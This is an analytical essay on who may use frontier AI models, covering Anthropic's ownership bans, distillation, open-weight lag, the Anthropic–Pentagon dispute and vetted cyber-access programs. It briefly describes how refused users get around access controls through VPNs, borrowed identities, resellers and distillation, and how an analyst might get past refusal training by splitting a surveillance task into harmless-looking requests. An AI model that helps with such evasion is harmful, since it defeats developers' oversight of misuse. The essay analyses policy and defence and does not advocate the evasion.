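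Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The firm passes the location filter, but its Chinese ownership is over the threshold, so Anthropic refuses it regardless of what it makes or who runs it. The rule was written for cases like this. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the Financial Times on a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that help their owners get around controls on US technology.

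Suppose the parent then sells a third of its stake and keeps 40%. The firm is now below the threshold, but Anthropic's wording also refers to control, and a 40% shareholder can control a company if small investors hold the rest or if it appoints most of the directors. Anthropic would have to judge whether the parent's remaining stake counts as control. It would also need to know who bought the 20% the parent sold, because if the buyer was a Singapore holding company that belongs to a second Chinese firm, Chinese companies would still own 60%.

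Longer chains of ownership are harder to assess. If the Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 80% of the customer, multiplying the two gives an indirect stake of 48%, and the customer is acceptable. But the parent controls the holding company, so one could also count the full 80%, in which case the customer is barred.

Anthropic's current *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to follow a separate policy on supported regions, and the clauses on who may use the service don't give an ownership percentage. Customers must answer "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify their identity, but the contract doesn't list the documents Anthropic may ask for. It ties these requests to the usage policy, not to the policy on regions, so a customer could argue that it doesn't have to hand over its shareholder register.

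A customer that won that argument could still lose access, because Anthropic may end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It may also suspend anyone it reasonably believes is breaking either policy, without liability for the customer's losses. A customer that objects can go to arbitration if 45 days of talks fail, but a firm that Anthropic never accepted as a customer has no such right.

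### Whether nationality is a good guide

Anthropic's main argument for the ownership rule is that the law in places like China can compel companies to "share data, cooperate with intelligence services" or take other actions that endanger national security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-Owned Entities*. If so, an honest customer may be as risky as a dishonest one, and no interview or background check would reveal an order that the government has not yet given. Anthropic also warned that subsidiaries could use its models to build products that end up serving hostile militaries. With a fixed ownership percentage, two firms with the same owners should also get the same answer, which is hard to guarantee when a committee decides each case.

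One objection is that nationality is a poor predictor of misuse. The ownership rule excludes a Chinese-owned maker of accounting software but not an American-owned company that a fraudster set up in Texas. The location filter excludes both human rights lawyers in Shanghai and the police who monitor them.

The argument about legal compulsion also applies to countries that Anthropic serves. A company in Egypt or Azerbaijan would probably find it very hard to refuse its own security service. The filter seems to track rivalry with the United States more closely than authoritarian rule, much as exploit sellers choose their buyers by alliance. This is defensible on balance-of-power grounds, since China could put an advanced model to far greater military use than Azerbaijan could. But the filter does little to stop ordinary crime. For that, developers need other controls, such as the separate vetting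 they require for their strongest hacking tools.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors away from its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised Silicon Valley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). But an Anthropic executive acknowledged that the rule would cost the company revenue.

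### How refused customers get in

Both filters work only as well as the seller's information about each account. Customers can hide their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, and Free Malaysia Today reported that people in China do this. Others register under a false or borrowed identity. Closing such an account achieves little if the user can soon open another.

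Resellers cause a similar problem by opening an account in a permitted country and passing on requests from people elsewhere. The developer may see only the reseller, not the people making the requests. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, but as with middlemen who sell spyware, the rule can be enforced only if someone discovers the resale.

A refused company may want access to a strong model for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The company sends the strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model can pick up some of the same abilities, even though the company never gets the strong model's weights. If its account is later cut off, the company still has the answers it collected.

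On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

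Distillation is common, as the Chinese officials say, and it is not illegal in itself, but the complaint is that a company took the outputs in breach of a contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models through its service, and OpenAI's terms also restrict this.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to The Decoder, distillation was one of Anthropic's reasons for the ownership rule, so if the official is right, refusing Chinese customers has partly failed at one of its aims.

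### How long a refusal lasts

Several of the accused companies publish open-weight models, which a refused buyer can download without permission. The effect of a refusal therefore depends largely on how far these models are behind the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

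| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, US models only, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The two cybersecurity figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. Some of Epoch's scores are also based on only a few tests. AISI had earlier measured the gap at 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

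The real lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, estimated that the gap is almost twice as large on tests with private questions as on public ones, though technical faults at the companies hosting the open models may have exaggerated the difference.

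Even so, a refusal only delays a buyer if a comparable model with public weights appears within months. In December 2026, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. A buyer whom Anthropic refused in June therefore had to wait about five months for a similar hacking ability, and nobody can refuse that buyer now that the weights are public.

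Open-model substitutes may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with the Claude models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The open models' built-in safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

How much the delay hinders a buyer depends on what the buyer needs. An army or a company that competes with others needs the best model available. By the time it can download the June model, its rivals have a better one, so it stays at a disadvantage for as long as downloadable models lag behind. A criminal who only needs a model good enough to break into poorly defended networks is held back only until the first such model can be downloaded.

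Defenders with early access to the stronger closed models can use the wait to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable model that nobody monitors. But they have to get the fixes to users quickly. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet in the version people had installed into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

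Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made it pointless to debate withholding Anthropic's Mythos. He was right that withholding could not work for long, but it was too early to call the debate moot. In October, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index scored 160, still below the 165 scored by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Those six months gave people time to fix software.

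### China's draft export controls

Governments can also decide who gets a model, as the US government did in its 2026 export order on Anthropic's models. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim is to prevent misuse, the same reason American developers give for their own restrictions.

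China's draft is almost the reverse of Anthropic's approach. Anthropic does not release its model weights and restricts who may use its hosted service. The draft would restrict companies that deploy certain models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or an API. It would also bind every Chinese seller. Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, so a Singapore firm that it refuses because of the firm's owner can still try OpenAI, whose country list is based only on location.

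Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, which is realistic because no license requirement could recall it. New releases are not exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so Beijing probably does not intend to stop Chinese companies from publishing models. If it did stop them, refusals by American developers would set buyers back for longer. By Raschka's figures for December 3, a refused buyer who could get only American open-weight models would have been 177 days behind the best closed models instead of 93.

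## Anthropic and the Pentagon: contract limits on a government buyer

The US Defense Department met all of Anthropic's conditions on a customer's country and ownership, so their dispute was over what an accepted customer may do with Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two limits on military use. The Pentagon then dropped the company as a supplier and declared it a risk to national security. One federal court has since ruled against the Pentagon and another for it.

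### What Anthropic allowed the military

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids customers from using its models to develop weapons or incite violence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military would struggle to work under those terms, so Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the government that still restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon used Claude under this policy from March 2025, according to an Anthropic court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

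The surveillance limit protected only Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Microsoft's terms, by contrast, forbid mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the terms, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that a news site sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They would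 also brief officials on new models, forecast the risks of those models and join simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced.

Later amendments were meant to extend this work to classified networks, and talks with Anthropic broke down over those amendments. By then Claude was already running on classified systems, some supplied by the defense contractor Palantir, so the Pentagon was trying to change the terms for software it relied on.

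### The two positions

The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its internal platform GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). Officials asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, so the demand did not apply to Anthropic alone.

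The Pentagon argued that defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On this view, elected officials and the law set the limits on what the military may do, and a contractor has no standing to add its own. The argument also has a practical side, since a commander who relies on Claude would need to know how Anthropic interprets "mass surveillance" and what the company might do if it disagreed with the commander's reading.

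Officials became more worried after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, wrote that the episode left "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record say Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that it had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The executive may have asked a question that others took as an objection, but the public accounts don't settle this.

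Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he objected to domestic surveillance on rights grounds. He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

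He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he thought current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He offered to help the Pentagon improve the AI's reliability, but says the department did not accept. This objection could lapse as models improve, while his objection to surveillance would get stronger.

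"All lawful purposes" would not have ruled out either use. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren 2026) that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. The department can also rewrite the directive, but must notify Congress within 30 days.

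The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon. OpenAI reported that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic and the Pentagon were mostly fighting over who would decide on such uses in the future.

### From deadline to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new term. According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and force it to drop the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He called the last two threats contradictory because they treated Anthropic as a danger but Claude as essential. He refused on February 26 but offered to keep supplying Claude while the Pentagon moved to another provider.

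The next day President Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The announcements banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

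The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The military kept using Claude in the meantime. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei had promised to provide the models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took, so the company did not use the war to pressure the Pentagon.

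### What OpenAI and the others accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the department agreed with OpenAI's prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on "human responsibility for the use of force", and that "we put them into our agreement" (The Intercept (2026)). He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

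The next day OpenAI published some of the contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on March 2 it added a stricter clause on surveillance.

| Supplier | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposed terms | No mass surveillance of Americans | No fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI, February 28 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
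| OpenAI, March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
| Google and six others, May 1 | Not published; "lawful operational use" allowed | Not published; "lawful operational use" allowed |

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as its general rule, then listed limits that mostly restate existing law and policy. Its weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to select their own targets, so the clause by itself prohibits less than Anthropic's flat ban. OpenAI says its contract keeps today's rules in force even if the government later changes them. The published text gives a date for the directive but not for "Department policy", so the Pentagon could argue that the phrase means whatever the policy is at the time.

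The first surveillance clause had a similar weakness, because it forbade only monitoring that was already illegal. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". The March 2 clause is much better. It covers data the government buys, which was Amodei's main example, and the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the clause applies only to "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover data on Americans that analysts collect while looking for something else.

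OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs its models only in the cloud, controls the safety software around them, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the contract does not allow. These controls have advantages over a contract term alone, but a model in the cloud could in principle still send targets to a weapon that has a data link, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI's monitoring works. The government redacted the whole section on "System Oversight" in the contract amendment of February 27.

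Another document suggests that the Pentagon wanted the model itself to refuse less often. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the department proposed this in a draft and removed it when the company objected. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Pentagon evidently asked for the clause, but it isn't clear that OpenAI ever agreed to it.

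Even less is public about the other suppliers. On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked whether it had offered any of the companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic.

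The documents on Google and xAI released to The Intercept contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified work, so the absence of one is weak evidence that they accepted fewer safeguards.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's determination of March 3 rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged its use in federal court in San Francisco, along with the president's order to other agencies. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to a decision under that act, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range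 of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA.

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on March 26. Duncan reports in *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk* that she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Lin (2026) specified in the order that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

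On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its order and Lin's injunction concerned different designations, and the case before Lin went ahead, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the order undid the injunction.

In July, the government's lawyers argued before Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. This is a serious reason for caution about any AI supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. On August 27, Lin ruled against the government in a 59-page decision, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage Claude. She noted that the Pentagon had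 kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech and the Fifth by denying Anthropic notice and a hearing. She also ruled against eight other agencies that had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

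The ruling didn't settle the matter, because the FASCSA designation was still in force. In an interview at a defense industry conference in September, Michael said there was "still a supply chain risk" and called the Washington case the more important one.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the decision in detail. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" to mean control skillfully and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain requests does both. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference.

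Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limited the law to subversive and deceptive acts, while Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or become a national security threat. CCIA makes a similar complaint, though its members have an interest in keeping control of their own contract terms.

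The two courts disagreed more about the government's motives than about what it may do. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The circuit court also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower § 3252.

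Neither court required the government to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon could lawfully end the relationship, according to MeriTalk, so a supplier may lose its contract because the government dislikes its terms. It remains unresolved whether the government may also keep the product out of other contractors' work for the military. Lin's ruling forbids this as retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit's allows it if the supplier's restrictions themselves create a risk. Neither court decided whether current AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether the government should be able to buy and analyze Americans' data without a warrant.

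Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As of November 20, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on. Unless the court reverses the decision, the FASCSA designation remains in force, and so does Lin's ruling against the other designation.

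### Whether Anthropic can switch Claude off

In a four-page memorandum it disclosed on March 19, the Pentagon called Anthropic a "hostile party". Michael had cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic answered that once Claude is running on classified systems, it "has no ability to access, alter, or shut it down". According to Anthropic, the Pentagon then changed its argument, saying its real concern was changes the company might make before delivering each new version.

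The D.C. Circuit based its decision on new versions too. It held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The ruling doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about versions already delivered. That claim comes from the company's own filings, but it fits how the military runs Claude. The shift in the government's argument also makes it more credible.

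If the claim is right, Anthropic could do little to enforce its two limits after delivery, because it couldn't see what analysts did with Claude or cut them off. Microsoft is in much the same position when its software runs on a customer's own servers. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know. If Anthropic can't tell whether its model was used in one of the most scrutinized strikes of the war, it is unlikely to notice a quiet surveillance program.

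Anthropic did have some control before delivery. It could train Claude to refuse certain requests, and that training would stay in the model on a classified network. But a model responds to the request it is given, so an analyst who wanted to profile thousands of people might get around the training by asking for one harmless-looking summary at a time. Anthropic could also withhold the next version, which would matter more as the old one became outdated.

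This put Anthropic in an awkward position in court. Showing that it could do little to enforce its limits would weaken the Pentagon's case that it was dangerous, but would also suggest that the limits were less effective. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has full control of its safety software, can update it while the military is using the models, and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. If the ability to alter a working system were the main danger, OpenAI would seem to be the greater risk. The Pentagon would presumably reply that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and so has less reason to interfere. That reply fits the D.C. Circuit's finding that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term led to its exclusion, and it makes the technical argument look secondary.

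### What the refusal achieved

The military still had access to advanced AI after the refusal. Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month. He said that people using Maven, a Palantir system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an interest in praising the replacements, but even if they were somewhat worse, they were evidently good enough for the Pentagon to switch.

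Anthropic's limits therefore never came close to de facto law. At least three competitors had models that could do the work, and the Pentagon was powerful enough to penalize Anthropic. Before buying anything under the Nimbus contract, Israel got Google and Amazon to give up their power to refuse. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to do the same after it had come to depend on Claude, but it could still stop using it.

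The timing suggests that Anthropic's refusal helped to get stronger wording into OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI's clause on purchased data appeared four days after Amodei's statement had drawn attention to that gap. But it also appeared during a public argument about whether OpenAI's first version meant anything, so OpenAI's critics may be responsible for much of the change. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk. The dispute gave Congress a reason to consider writing such limits into law.

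Anthropic kept its two limits, but it told the court in March that the government's ban could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Amodei had earlier said that the designation left the vast majority of the company's customers unaffected. The benefit of keeping the limits is harder to identify. Anthropic can say that the military will not use new versions of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons, but it can't say the same of the models that replaced Claude.

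Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it, and that his first priority was to have several. The next company to refuse will probably have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

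## Vetted access to AI models that find and exploit software flaws

Anthropic uses country and ownership rules to decide who may use its ordinary models. In April 2026 the company judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to sell on those terms. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and turn them into exploits better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to organizations it had chosen. Anthropic has since expanded that small group into a trusted access program. OpenAI also has such a program, which gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public.

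### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in video software, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

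Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and thought some would not be careful about who used them. In June it estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. Its plan, Project Glasswing, was to let defenders use Mythos first so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

An exploit broker loses money when a software maker fixes a flaw, whereas Glasswing exists to get flaws fixed. But a Mythos customer can keep producing new exploits, while a broker's customer gets one. Anthropic hosts the model, so it can cut a customer off, but it can't take back exploits the customer has already made.

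### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic named eleven outside partners in its April announcement. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model.

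On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new organizations had to meet the company's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

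In August Anthropic found a way to share some of the benefits of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people give the model their own instructions, and that a customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes is much less dangerous. Large business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, and security companies would build the model into their tools. Anthropic was already selling a public version of the same model, Claude Fable 5, which blocks hacking work that has both defensive and offensive uses.

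On October 6 Anthropic opened direct access to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. It moved the existing Glasswing members into the highest of three tiers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three current tiers of access. All three include the Mythos models, up to Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic relaxes its filters further at each tier.

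| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Work it covers | Handling attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of professional security testing | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet |
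| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it has basic account security.

Red Team Access requires evidence of a professional record. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. Companies and governments that test their own systems must confirm that someone in authority approves each test beforehand. Every applicant at this level must also confirm that it runs background checks.

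Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application "in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't explain who decides if the two disagree.

Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Members also need separate approval for each service they sell with the model's help, which gives Anthropic at least a chance to examine resellers before they start selling. Their clients may not give the model instructions.

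Anthropic keeps data on members' use of the models to watch for misuse, and by default its staff review activity that automated systems flag. It can therefore see far more of what customers do after a sale than NSO or Paragon claims to see. However, organizations that already have an exemption from data retention may keep that exemption for internal work, and outsiders can't tell which organizations these are.

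Anthropic has also published its reasons for turning organizations away. Much like the ownership rule, the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* mentions the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, the kinds of agencies that buy Pegasus and Graphite. But a government agency's own testing team may apply.

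A refused applicant can try again after seven days. The terms describe no appeal inside or outside Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but in December it was still choosing the members itself, with the US government's help at the top tier.

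### OpenAI's Daybreak

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. The program is now called Daybreak. Since August it has had two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorized attacks and exploit development.

OpenAI screens users' requests with filters outside the model, and it trains the model to refuse some of the requests that get through. In August, OpenAI removed the filters for the Blue tier, but the model could still refuse. For the Red tier, it added models it had trained to refuse less often.

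OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, completed 95%, so getting the models' help with the most dangerous work depended almost entirely on admission to Red.

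That still seems to be so. Under its current terms, OpenAI relaxes safeguards for Blue members on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Red members get fewer refusals on the newest models too. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on November 5, requires a further approval. Anthropic is less restrictive here, because even an individual with Defense Access can use Mythos.

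An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to sign in. Red is for organizations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form asks whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A small firm would find it hard to prove that it can, and even harder to predict OpenAI's decision. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence is much more specific. Under OpenAI's stated policy, buying its products doesn't guarantee access, even for a large customer.

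Daybreak membership does not exempt customers from data retention. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that some members feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The records that let a developer catch malicious customers also contain honest researchers' unpublished work, so members have to trust the developer too.

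OpenAI gives refused applicants little help. In August, it told them that verification "does not support retries or appeals". Its November guidance allows another attempt when the system offers one, but support staff still cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

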